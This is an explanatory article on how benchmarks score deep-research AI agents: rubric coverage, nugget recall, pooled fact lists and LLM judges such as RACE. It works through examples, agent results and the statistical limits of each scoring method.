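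The filters select criteria that separate the ten products, but these criteria may miss what all ten leave out. The models wrote the criteria from the products' reports, so they were unlikely to list anything that no report contained. If they did, the discrimination filter would remove the criterion because every report failed it. An agent could therefore score 100% and still omit something that any analyst would consider essential.

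The consistency filter may also favour simple requirements, because it requires unanimous verdicts, which are probably less likely for criteria that need more judgment. When one model marked the same reports three times, its verdicts varied on 10.0% of the criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions.

### How the scoring rule can change the ranking

InfoMiner's formula gives every requirement the same weight. In ResearchRubrics, weights run from −5 to 5, with 4 and 5 reserved for things a report cannot do without. Negative weights are for faults, so a report that meets a negative criterion loses points:

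score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

The mark is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

A hypothetical alternative to the Lopez report mentions all ten requirements but fully meets only five. The four essential requirements have a weight of 5 each and the other six have a weight of 2 each, for a total of 32.

| | Lopez report | Rival report |
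|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | 4 met | 1 met, 3 partly met |
| Other requirements | 2 met, 2 partly met, 2 missed | 4 met, 2 partly met |

Another criterion, with a weight of −5, penalizes presenting facts about someone else as facts about Lopez. The Lopez report incurs this penalty because of the two claims about the surgeon, but the rival report does not.

| Scoring rule | Lopez report | Rival report |
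|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, half credit | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Equal weights, no half credit | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Unequal weights, half credit | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Unequal weights, half credit and the penalty | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The rival leads under the first and last rules, and the Lopez report leads under the other two. With unequal weights, the Lopez report earns 20 points for the essential requirements and 6 for the others, for a score of 26/32, or 0.81. The 5-point penalty lowers that to 21/32, or 0.66. If the judge decided that two stray sentences only partly met the negative criterion, the penalty would be 2.5 points, and the Lopez report would lead again with 0.73.

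Removing half credit makes the marking stricter on requirements but more lenient on faults. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with three criteria from the social media prompt. A report meets one worth 5 points, misses one worth 3 and partly commits a fault worth −4. It scores 3 points with half credit and 5 without it, because the partial fault no longer counts.

*DRACO* can subtract 500 points for dangerous medical advice, while a criterion can add at most 20. The final score cannot fall below zero. Two versions of Perplexity's agent had the same 79.2% pass rate on the medical tasks when all criteria counted equally, but their weighted scores were 80.5% and 73.6%. A reader with a medical question would probably care more about the weighted score, since the pass rate counts dangerous advice as one failure among about 34 criteria.

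### Whether people would give the same marks

Nine people marked the 303 reports in the ResearchRubrics study, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of three judge models, using an F1 score averaged across the possible verdicts. The average was 0.72 to 0.76 when the options were "met" and "not met", but only 0.53 to 0.57 when "partly met" was added. Some drop was likely, because agreement by chance is less common with three options. Giving half credit for "partly met" also did not separate the agents better. Gemini led Perplexity by 11 points with half credit and by 13 without it.

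The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples in brackets raised it by one to three points when there were two possible verdicts. When a language model rewrote the criteria in more detail, agreement fell by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automatic expansion can't replace expert work. But they instructed the model to add missing information, so the longer criteria may have included requirements that the people had not checked.

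For FinResearchBench II, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each marked 4,052 criterion-report pairs. Two analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time on average, while a model and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time. Luan and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, 98.7%, but it covers only the 2,867 cases in which the three analysts were unanimous, as were the three models. Across all cases, the analysts' majority verdict matched the models' 90.4% of the time.

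Disagreements among the analysts limit the precision of all these scores. All three gave the same verdict in only 77% of cases, even though they only had to answer yes or no to a written criterion. Experts may well agree less on which criteria belong in the list. In ResearchRubrics and DRACO, reviewers revised a shared draft, so we can't tell from either how much two lists would differ if experts wrote them separately.

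RubricAtlas has a weaker check of its two judge models against human judgment. Its first author, a finance student who helped design the system, marked 300 checkpoints without seeing the models' verdicts. The models had disagreed on 100 of these, or a third, compared with their usual rate of about 15%. The author agreed with the models on 169 of the 200 checkpoints where they agreed with each other, a figure calculated from the published totals. On the other 100, the author sided with one model 54 times and the other 46 times, so neither was clearly more reliable.

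In the study by Wang and colleagues, one author also checked whether 297 questions from expert reports matched the general questions that the language model had assigned them to. About 78% matched well, 15% partly and 7% not at all. The team acknowledges that this is not independent validation. Perplexity's team chose the main judge for DRACO after an internal comparison with human judges, but does not report the results of that comparison.

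### Recent scores and why they are not comparable

In September 2026 the LongCat team, part of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, compared its research agent with three commercial ones.

| | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 46.72 | 64.92 |

All four agents scored 18 to 28 points higher on ResearchRubrics than on DeepResearch Bench II. Much of the gap probably comes from the criteria. DeepResearch Bench II requires many specific facts from one article, and LongCat's reports contained only 46.4% of them but met 83.1% of the presentation criteria. ResearchRubrics also uses weights and penalties, while DeepResearch Bench II counts all criteria within a task equally. The judge models differed too, with GPT-5.5 used for DeepResearch Bench II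 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for ResearchRubrics.

Even scores in the same column are not fully comparable. Some agents had no score for some tasks, and the LongCat team left those tasks out of those agents' averages. Claude's overall score on ResearchRubrics came from an outside source, and the team could not verify it because they did not have its scores for individual tasks. The team also tested design choices for LongCat on some questions from both benchmarks, which may have given LongCat an advantage.

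Comparisons with older results also depend on whether half credit was given. Sharma and colleagues gave Gemini's 2025 agent 67.7% with half credit and 61.5% without it. The LongCat team did not use half credit, so its score of 64.92 for Gemini should be compared with 61.5, which makes it a small improvement rather than a decline.

The five benchmarks have different rules and different leaders:

| | Criteria per task | How they count | Highest score in these studies |
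|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 26 | Weights from −5 to 5 | LongCat, 79.8 |
| DRACO | 39 | Weights from −500 to 20 | Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6, 70.5 |
| RubricAtlas | 82 | Averages by question, with less common questions counting double | Claude Opus 5.5, 59.5 |
| FinResearchBench II | 25 | Equally | Kimi, 58.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 71 | Equally within each task | LongCat, 51.4 |

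Claude's lead over GLM-5.3, which scored 57.5 in RubricAtlas, is only two points and could be due to chance. All the agents in that study used the same research software, so the result applies to Claude as a model and not to Anthropic's own research product.

Perplexity's results are the most inconsistent. Its agent led the finance tasks in DRACO with 71.0% but came last in FinResearchBench II, which is entirely about finance. Perplexity built DRACO, which is a reason to suspect bias, though its method of choosing tasks seems to work against its own product. DRACO is also in English, while the questions in FinResearchBench II are in Chinese, and the product may have changed between the tests.

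Changing only the judge model can move a score by 20 points or more. In *DRACO*, Perplexity's best agent scored 70.5% when Gemini 3 Pro marked its reports, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable across the three judges. The top four places were the same, but further down, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by about five points with the Gemini judge and lost to it by about nine with the Claude judge.

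### When a mention passes for an analysis

A report can sometimes meet a criterion without supporting research. The rubric for the social media prompt gives 5 points for identifying at least five areas of society, and one sentence that lists mental health, politics, education, the economy and relationships might be enough. Other criteria in the rubric may require evidence for each area, but a judge marks them separately.

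RubricAtlas tries to prevent this by breaking an analysis into parts. A report that lists an oil company's production, reserves and costs gets some credit for the figures, but none for a missing comparison. The rule against substitutes, such as industry averages, had little effect because one judge applied it in about 1% of cases and the other in 0.6%. Either the agents rarely used substitutes or the judges often missed them.

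Wang and colleagues also altered 30 reports to test the scores. When they deleted every passage that answered a particular question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. When they made the reports 40% longer with irrelevant or repeated text, they detected no gain, although the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about three points. They did not test adding on-topic text that says little, which is the kind most likely to pass for analysis.

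Longer reports tend to score higher, probably because they cover more requirements. In the ResearchRubrics study, Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's 1,800. Length and score had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.28 within Gemini's reports and within OpenAI's. Unlike fact density, a coverage score does not fall when a report gets longer. Unless the rubric includes a penalty for added material, an agent can include some for every requirement it can think of without lowering its score.

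### Old lists and unlisted findings

A list of requirements can go out of date quickly. One user question in FinResearchBench II was whether a company's shares would rise or fall the next day. Criteria drawn from reports written that week would be little use for judging a report written months later.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by putting a date in the question. A task in DeepResearch Bench II asks for a review of AI in portfolio management that covers methods up to April 2024. The list can then stay fixed, but the task no longer tests whether an agent can find recent work. LongCat's report on this task left out the economist Jack Treynor and a method called constant proportion portfolio insurance, and those omissions will still count against a report years from now.

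The coverage score gives no credit for useful findings that are missing from the expert's list. Suppose the Lopez report had revealed that a regulator was investigating her firm over battery fires. A reader might consider this the most important fact in the profile, but the score would stay at 0.70 because the expert didn't know about it. The agent could even score higher by replacing this finding with a sentence about Lopez's university. Evaluators could add a criterion for important discoveries outside the list, but the judge would then have to decide what is important without an expert's guidance.

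FinResearchBench II partly solves this problem because its criteria come from the reports. If one product discovers the investigation, a model can turn it into a criterion that the other nine fail. A new product's discoveries could not become criteria, because its reports were not used to write the list. Luan and colleagues ran a similar test. They chose criteria using the results of seven products, then ranked all ten. The rankings stayed close to the original, with an average correlation of 0.978. But the models had written the candidate criteria from all ten products' reports, so the test does not show how a new product with unusual findings would rank.

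## Completeness against lists of known facts

An expert's requirements are usually broad, such as explaining how Maria Lopez came to run her firm. A finer test uses a list of single facts that a full answer should contain, which researchers call nuggets. A judge checks which of them appear in the report:

nugget recall = listed nuggets in the report / all listed nuggets

precision = claims that match a listed nugget / all claims in the report

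Suppose researchers list 25 facts for a profile of Lopez, and 10 of the report's 20 distinct claims each match a different listed fact. Recall is 10/25, or 0.40, precision is 10/20, or 0.50, and F1 is 0.44.

Both scores depend on how complete the list is, and for most subjects nobody knows the full list. Two of the ten unmatched claims are about the surgeon and should count as errors. But one of the uncited claims might be true and missing from the list, and it would still lower precision. An incomplete list can also make recall too high. If the web contains another 15 facts about Lopez that are in neither the list nor the report, true recall is 10/40, or 0.25, rather than 0.4.

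### From TREC to automatic scoring

The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to compare search systems. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, trace it to a question-answering contest in 2003. An assessor read relevant documents and listed the facts, or "nuggets", that belonged in an answer. The assessor marked nuggets as "vital" if a good answer had to include them and "okay" if not, then ticked off the ones each system's answer contained, however they were worded.

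Pradeep and colleagues automated both steps for TREC's 2024 contest, in which systems wrote answers of up to 400 words. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents, builds a list of short nuggets, labels each one vital or okay and keeps at most 20. It then decides whether an answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains.

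One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. These are five of its nuggets, checked against one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Yes |
| They waged wars to capture more | Vital | No |
| They traded captives for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| The trade's scale depended on them | Vital | Yes |
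| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

If these five nuggets were the whole list, the answer would score 0.50 (2/4) on vital nuggets and 0.40 (2/5) on all five. Half credit for partial matches would raise the score on all five to 0.60.

NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question, but about an hour to edit a machine's draft. Fully automatic scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order as scores for which people edited the nuggets and matched them by hand, with a correlation of 0.887. But for individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.490. It rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and the model did only the matching. Automatic scores can therefore rank systems over many questions, but they are unreliable for judging whether a single report is complete.

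*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 contest, which used longer requests and divided each into subtopics. An answer covers a subtopic if it fully contains at least one nugget about it, which is easier than containing every nugget. In an example on the place of sport in society, the answer contains one of three vital nuggets but covers two of four subtopics.

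TREC held the contest again in 2026, and the entries included the research agents described in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026). *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) automatically generates nuggets as questions with answers.

### Pooling what several agents find

In 2003, the assessors took their nuggets from a pool of documents that the competing systems had returned. Evaluators can pool facts in the same way by collecting the findings of every agent they test, verifying them and merging them into one list.

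Suppose agents A and B both write a profile of Lopez. A finds ten verified facts and B finds eight, including six of A's, so the pool has 12 facts. The evaluators then test agent C, which finds 12 facts, eight of them new, so the pool grows to 20.

| | Verified facts | Recall before C joins | Recall after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Agent B | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
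| Agent C | 12 | | 12/20 = 0.60 |

A and B lose much of their recall although their reports haven't changed. A stays ahead of B because both have the same denominator. In an average over many subjects, their order could change, since C might add many facts to one subject's list and none to another's.

Leaving C's findings out of the pool would be worse, because C would then match only four of the 12 listed facts and come last with a recall of 0.33, although it found the most facts. A pooled benchmark therefore needs an update for every new agent, and each update makes the older scores obsolete.

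The overlap between agents gives a rough estimate of how many facts they have all missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from two rounds of trapping. B found six of A's ten facts, or 60%. If B found 60% of all the facts that exist, its eight facts imply a total of about 13, only one more than the pool of 12. But C's results show there are at least 20. Agents that use similar search engines tend to find the same prominent facts and miss the same obscure ones, so a large overlap can make a list look more complete than it is.

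### PolitNuggets and the careers of 400 politicians

*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) uses a growing pool to test how well agents reconstruct political careers. The benchmark covers 200 American legislators and 200 cabinet members from other countries, with more than 10,000 facts about their jobs, party roles, education and relatives.

The initial list consisted of verified findings from a first batch of runs. When a later run produced a new fact, GPT-5-mini checked it against the agent's saved passages, and it was added to the list if those passages supported it. Zhu then scored every agent against the final list. The main scores leave out facts already on the politician's Wikipedia page, so they measure what an agent can add to that page.

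Zhu scores events and details separately. An agent gets credit for a career event if it reports the right role, organisation and years. To get credit for the details, it must also give the exact official title and the start and end months to within one month. A profile that puts Lopez's appointment in the right year, 2021, but in June instead of March would get credit for the event but not the details.

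Four models ran in Zhu's own framework, in which a supervisor keeps a list of gaps and a searcher tries to fill them. Zhu also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. These are the results from late 2025 for agents that started with the politician's Wikipedia text:

| | Event precision | Event recall | Event F1 | Detail F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, US | 0.890 | 0.703 | 0.768 | 0.501 |
| Grok 4 Fast, non-US | 0.872 | 0.620 | 0.712 | 0.475 |
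| Gemini Deep Research, US | 0.912 | 0.678 | 0.778 | 0.505 |
| Gemini Deep Research, non-US | 0.892 | 0.577 | 0.701 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, US | 0.896 | 0.529 | 0.638 | 0.407 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-US | 0.867 | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.485 |
| Qwen3-80B, US | 0.811 | 0.389 | 0.510 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-80B, non-US | 0.748 | 0.276 | 0.412 | 0.291 |

Zhu appears to have calculated the F1 scores for Gemini Deep Research (0.778) and Grok (0.768) on American events differently. Gemini's is the F1 of its average precision and average recall, while Grok's seems to be the average of its F1 scores for individual politicians. If Grok's score were calculated the same way as Gemini's, it would be 0.786, slightly higher than Gemini's.

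Every agent missed more events than it invented. About 11% of the events Grok reported for American politicians were unsupported, but it missed about 30% of the events on the list. Zhu concludes that low recall is the main problem, which holds for events but less clearly for details. When Grok was scored on details instead of events, its precision on American politicians fell from 0.890 to 0.595 and its recall from 0.703 to 0.452. Around 40% of what it reported therefore failed the stricter test, presumably most often because of the month or title.

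Grok's profile of Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister, has the same pattern. The judge classified 32 of its 33 entries as fully supported, but the profile fully matched 23 of the 36 facts on Solheim's list, partly matched five and missed eight. Five of the missing facts were posts he took up after leaving the United Nations in 2018. The count of supported entries also slightly overstates the profile's precision, since one of them is a sibling whose name is given as "NA".

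GPT-5-mini had lenient instructions to choose "likely true" when the evidence was thin, but it seems to have accepted few false facts. Zhu rechecked 2,243 accepted facts about 100 politicians with a separate search service and found that 82 (3.7%) were false. That check could not reveal facts that every agent had missed, so true recall is probably lower than the table shows.

Most agents did worse on politicians outside the United States. The largest fall in event F1 in Zhu's tables is 19%, for Qwen3-80B, although the paper's introduction mentions falls of up to about 40%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started with the Wikipedia text, however, it did better on non-US details than on US ones, by a statistically significant margin. Zhu attributes the general gap to scarcer English sources and to models' difficulty with other languages. But the Americans were legislators and the others were ministers,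 so language may not explain the whole gap.

### Questions with a closed list of answers

Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by using only questions with a definite set of answers. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee et al., 2026) contains 900 such questions. One is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Specifying the source and year makes the answer definite. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the question writer's answers, and the team resolved any differences and dropped ambiguous questions.

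This checking matters because the list is fixed, so if an agent finds a correct country that the reviewers overlooked, that country counts as an error.

Google's Gemini Deep Research had the highest F1, at 81.9%, but its answer matched the list exactly on only 66.1% of the questions. On another 10.3%, it found everything but added something wrong. It got nothing right on about 10%, and found only some of the answers on the remaining 14% or so. These scores date from January 2026, and current agents would probably do better.

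LiveDRBench, the benchmark from Java and colleagues, also has known answers, but it checks the evidence for each one as well. A claim can have sub-claims, such as the year, venue and link for a dataset that the agent had to identify:

credit for a claim = (1 if the claim is right, otherwise 0) × share of its sub-claims that are right

An agent that names the right dataset and gets two of the three sub-claims right earns 0.67. If all three are wrong, it earns nothing, because it may have remembered the name without doing the research. Precision is the total credit divided by the number of claims the agent made, and recall is the total credit divided by the number on the answer list.

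This rule greatly lowers scores when agents find an answer without its source. In one set of tasks, an agent had to identify a material from its measured properties and name the paper that reported them. OpenAI's agent had an F1 of 0.735 for the papers and 0.504 for the materials, but 0.314 when both had to be correct. A stricter version of the score uses the lowest credit given to any claim instead of the average, so an agent that lists 29 of 30 films scores zero for recall.

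Even these known answers were incomplete. Java and colleagues checked every claim from the agents they tested and added the correct ones to the lists, which is a form of pooling. This gives those agents an advantage over agents tested later, unless someone checks the later agents' unlisted claims too.

On LiveDRBench, as in Zhu's study, precision was higher than recall for all three commercial agents. OpenAI's agent scored 0.63 for precision and 0.52 for recall, Perplexity's 0.46 and 0.29, and Google's 0.31 and 0.22. Unlike Zhu's agents, they also got many claims wrong.

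### A list drawn from Wikipedia

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built their lists before testing any agent. They chose 48 Wikipedia articles, such as those on the Hugo Award and the Cray-1 computer, and followed links up to three steps from each. Claude Opus 4.8 selected the useful links and turned each into a yes-or-no question about whether a report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. This produced 144 research tasks with about 306 questions each.

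The agent sees only a general research request. Its report gets a breadth score for how many directions it covers and a depth score for how far it follows them. For each fact, *x* is 1 if the report covers it and 0 if not:

breadth = 0.6*x* + 0.4*b*

depth = 0.25*x* + 0.75*d* × (0.75 + 0.25*x*)

Here *b* is the average breadth of the facts one step further out, and *d* is their average depth, weighted toward the better-covered ones. A fact with nothing beyond it scores *x* on both. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth.

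For a branch with one main fact and two follow-up facts, the scores would be:

| The report covers | Share of facts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the main fact | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Only the two follow-up facts | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score of the 16 agents, at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. Perplexity's research agent scored slightly higher than Grok on depth (54.1% against 53.7%) but much lower on breadth (40.0% against 49.1%), although its reports averaged about 9,000 words and Grok's 1,700.

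Since one Claude model built the tasks and another came first, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 build new versions of ten tasks. Claude Opus 5 still led, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to show how much of the original lead came from the choice of builder.

Using Wikipedia for the lists may also favour agents that search it. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% when it could search only a copy of Wikipedia and 36.5% when it searched the web. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but an agent probably finds the listed facts more easily when it searches their source. DRBench Pro counts only facts on its Wikipedia lists, whereas Zhu's main scores count only facts that are not on Wikipedia, so an agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

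| | Source of the list | A correct fact that is not on it |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | Documents judged relevant | Earns nothing |
| PolitNuggets | Verified findings of the tested agents | Joins the list |
| DeepSearchQA | Human researchers | Counts as an error |
| LiveDRBench | Known answers and findings of the tested agents | Joined the list in the original tests |
| DRBench Pro | Links between Wikipedia articles | Earns nothing |

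### When to stop searching

An agent can't calculate its own recall because it doesn't have the list of known facts. When a search for Lopez's first job returns nothing, the information may not be online, or the agent may have used the wrong search terms. The agent has to decide whether to keep searching, and Gupta and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important skill their benchmark tests.

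Zhu's framework gives the searcher three attempts at each gap before the supervisor moves on, and it ends a run after at most 100 calls to the model. Some limit is necessary, because in early trials GPT-5-mini often repeated the same searches until it reached the cap. Zhu dropped that model from the comparison. But three attempts may be too few to find an obscure fact in a foreign archive, so the limit may account for part of the missing recall.

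Searching more does not guarantee better coverage. In the study by Java and colleagues, Google's agent made about 63 searches per task but missed more than half of the necessary ones. DeepResearcher, an open-source agent, covered 53.4% of the necessary searches while making only about ten searches per task. OpenAI's agent covered the most and made about 98.

The scoring formula also affects when an agent should stop adding answers. F1 penalises only fairly unlikely guesses, although Gupta and colleagues write that it strictly penalises guessing. Adding an answer raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The earlier list of eight films, six of them correct, had an F1 of 0.60. Adding a film with a 40% chance of being right raises the expected F1 to 0.61. A reader who needs a reliable list would prefer the agent to leave that film out, or at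 least to mark it as uncertain.

### Whether every missing fact should count equally

Zhu's scores give each fact the same weight, so the names of Solheim's four children count as much as four government posts. Eight of the 36 facts on his full list are names of relatives. This weighting might suit a genealogist, but a political historian would probably disagree with it.

Weighting every fact equally can also distort a score when a list has many more minor facts than major ones. About 80% of the questions in DRBench Pro concern links three steps from the main subject, and only 3% concern links one step away. A simple count would therefore depend mainly on the most remote facts.

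Huang and colleagues tested whether this matters to readers. Three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10, covering six agents on each of 12 tasks. The team then compared the experts' rankings of overall quality with three ways of scoring the same verdicts:

| Scoring rule | Average correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| Every fact counts equally | 0.597 |
| Each distance from the main subject counts equally | 0.718 |
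| Combined breadth and depth | 0.833 |

Balancing the three distances without the elaborate formulas achieved about half of the improvement. Each task had only six reports to rank, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the results are reasonable evidence against using a plain count.

TREC's division into vital and okay facts is a simpler remedy. If eight of the 25 facts on Lopez's list were vital and the report contained six of those, its vital recall would be 0.75, compared with 0.40 for the whole list. However, the main TREC score ignores okay facts, so two reports with the same vital facts tie even if one has far more useful detail. LiveDRBench allows a weight for each claim, and Gupta and colleagues suggest separating core answers from peripheral ones in future versions of DeepSearchQA.

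A person or a model still has to decide which facts are vital. In 2024, NIST's assessors wrote their own lists for 20 questions and marked 59% of their nuggets as vital, while GPT-4o marked 70% of its own for the same questions. Part of the difference may be because the two lists contained different nuggets. But if a model labels most facts as vital, the label does little to distinguish serious omissions from minor ones.

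## Language models as judges, compared with experts

Evaluators use language models to decide which facts are vital, extract claims from a report, check whether sources support those claims, mark the report against criteria and sometimes score the whole report. Every benchmark in *DRACO*'s comparison of deep research benchmarks uses language models as judges. Experts could do this work, but Du and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one report thoroughly.

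When one judging step feeds the next, mistakes carry over. Suppose a report has 100 cited claims. If a model finds 90% of them and recognises 80% of those as checkable, 72 claims reach the judge. If the judge gives the right verdict on 90% of these, about 65 of the original 100 claims are judged correctly.

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| In the report | 80 | 20 |
| Extracted | 72 | 18 |
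| Recognised as checkable | 58 | 14 |
| Judged to be supported | 52 | 1 |

The evaluator counts 53 supported claims out of 72, so citation accuracy is 74% instead of 80%, and the report gets 53 effective citations instead of 80. If the evaluator misses supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, the missed claims greatly reduce the count but don't change the percentage, which falls only because of wrong verdicts.

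The rates are round numbers, but tests of DEER's claim checker gave similar rates. Han and colleagues found that the claims GPT-5-mini extracted covered 90.7% of those that experts had listed, as judged by GPT-5. GPT-5-mini extracted 5.2 claims per paragraph, compared with the experts' 7.2, so either each of its claims contained more information or GPT-5 judged coverage leniently.

A mistake at one step can cause another at the next. For example, a judge may reject a true claim because the extractor left a pronoun in it.

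### How RACE marks a report

RACE, the report-quality score in DeepResearch Bench, uses a language model at nearly every step:

1. The judge reads the task and divides the weight among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE uses the average weights.
2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria specific to the task and gives each one a weight.
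3. A model removes the citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can disturb the scoring.
4. The judge marks the report and a reference report on every criterion. The reference is an existing report on the same task.
5. A program combines the marks into one weighted average for each report and compares the two averages.

In an example from the judge's instructions, the task is to analyse whether electric car charging stations in the suburbs would be a good investment. Insight gets the largest weight (0.35) and readability the smallest (0.15), because the value of such a report lies mostly in its analysis.

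The final formula is:

RACE score = 100 × report's average / (report's average + reference's average)

Here is how the invented report on Maria Lopez might do, with marks out of 10:

| | Weight | Lopez report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 8 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.3 | 8 | 6 |
| Instruction-following | 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 8.0 | 7.0 |

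The Lopez report scores 100 × 8 / (8 + 7), or 53.3. The judge receives no citations and opens no web pages, so it can't detect that four of the cited pages don't support the claims that cite them.

The criteria are another possible source of error. If the judge omits a criterion that an expert would consider essential, the score won't account for it, even if the marking is accurate. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), from the same laboratory, warns that criteria written by models can differ from what experts want.

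### Why 50 is not half marks

A RACE score of 50 means that the judge gave the report and the reference the same average. Both could be excellent or both could be poor. If the reference averages 7.0, other reports score as follows:

| Report's average | RACE score |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 33.3 |
| 6.0 | 46.2 |
| 7.0 | 50.0 |
| 8.0 | 53.3 |
| 10.0 | 58.8 |

Du and colleagues scored each report relative to a reference report because judges tended to give uniformly high marks to reports they read alone. A report that matches its reference scores 50, and a perfect report would score only 58.8. The references came from reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote in April 2025.

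In the original results, Gemini's own agent scored 48.88, close to the score expected when a product is compared with its own work. OpenAI's scored 46.98, which means its average mark was about 11% below the reference's. In results for a later version of the paper, published in 2026, Du and colleagues gave LangChain's open-source agent, running on GPT-5, a score of 50.60, which is above parity.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 58.03 for their agent, DuMate-DeepResearch. That means its marks were about 38% higher than the reference's, or 9.7 out of 10 if the reference averages 7.0. However, the judge marks the reference again in every comparison, so it may give the reference lower marks when the other report is better. Either way, the old reference leaves little room to measure further progress.

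On 11 May 2026, Du and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.5 as the leaderboard's judge, because Google planned to withdraw the older model in June. They put results from the two judges on separate leaderboards and stopped accepting scores from the old judge after May. They also changed how the software removes citations from very long reports. The announcement mentioned no new reference reports, so a score of 50 presumably still means parity with Gemini in April 2025.

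An agent's RACE score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. Steel.dev (2026), which publishes a leaderboard for DRACO, similarly notes that each score depends on the agent's software, its model and the judge.

### How closely RACE matches experts

To test RACE, Du and colleagues collected reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks in DeepResearch Bench. They did not include the 50 English tasks. Three experts scored all four reports on each task. In total, more than 70 experts with master's degrees spent 225 hours on the work, and none scored reports for more than three tasks. The experts had only basic scoring instructions, so they did not follow RACE's criteria.

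The four reports per task make six pairs, so there were 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the judge preferred the same report as the experts did on average. They also calculated two kinds of correlation. One compares the four agents' average scores over all the tasks. The other compares the scores of the four reports within each task and averages the results.

| | Agreement on pairs | Correlation of agents' averages | Average correlation within tasks |
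|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain prompt | 58.9% | 0.989 | 0.40 |
| RACE with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| RACE with GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 0.897 | 0.65 |
| RACE with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 0.901 | 0.65 |
| RACE with Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.0% | 0.868 | 0.67 |

The last three rows come from the search for a new judge in 2026, which used the same 200 reports.

The experts agreed with one another on only 68.4% of pairs, and Du and colleagues point out that RACE did better. This comparison probably favours RACE. The paper scores RACE against the average of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's opinion, whereas the experts' figure presumably compares individuals. A fairer test would measure how often one expert agrees with the average of the other two.

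The 2026 announcement has a similar problem. It puts the new judges 1.3 to 3 points above the experts, but it compares the judges' average across four different measures with the experts' agreement on pairs. On pairs alone, the judges lead by 2.2 to 4.2 points.

Much of RACE's improvement over a plain prompt came from the reference report and the task-specific criteria. Agreement on pairs fell from 71.3% to 66.6% without the reference and to 68.3% with the same criteria for every task. Removing all the weights hardly mattered, as agreement was still 71.1%.

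### Agreeing on averages but not on single reports

With the plain prompt, the judge agreed with the experts on 58.9% of pairs, not much better than chance, yet its average scores for the four agents had a correlation of 0.989 with the experts' averages. Both results can be correct because a judge's random errors largely cancel when scores are averaged over many reports.

If agent A's reports are always 2 points better than agent B's on a 100-point scale, and the judge's score for each report has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the judge will prefer A's report only about 61% of the time. This is because the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. Over 50 tasks, the standard deviation of the error in the average difference falls to 7.1 / √50, or about 1 point, and the judge will rank A above B about 98% of the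 time.

A benchmark with enough tasks can therefore rank agents using a fairly unreliable judge. But the same judge isn't reliable enough to determine whether the Lopez report is better than one rival report, even if its correlation with experts is 0.99.

That correlation is also less informative than it looks, because it rests on four points. If one agent is clearly better than the rest and another clearly worse, almost any sensible judge will get a high correlation. A shift in one agent's average can lower it considerably, which may be why GPT-5.5 did better than the old judge on pairs but worse on averages.

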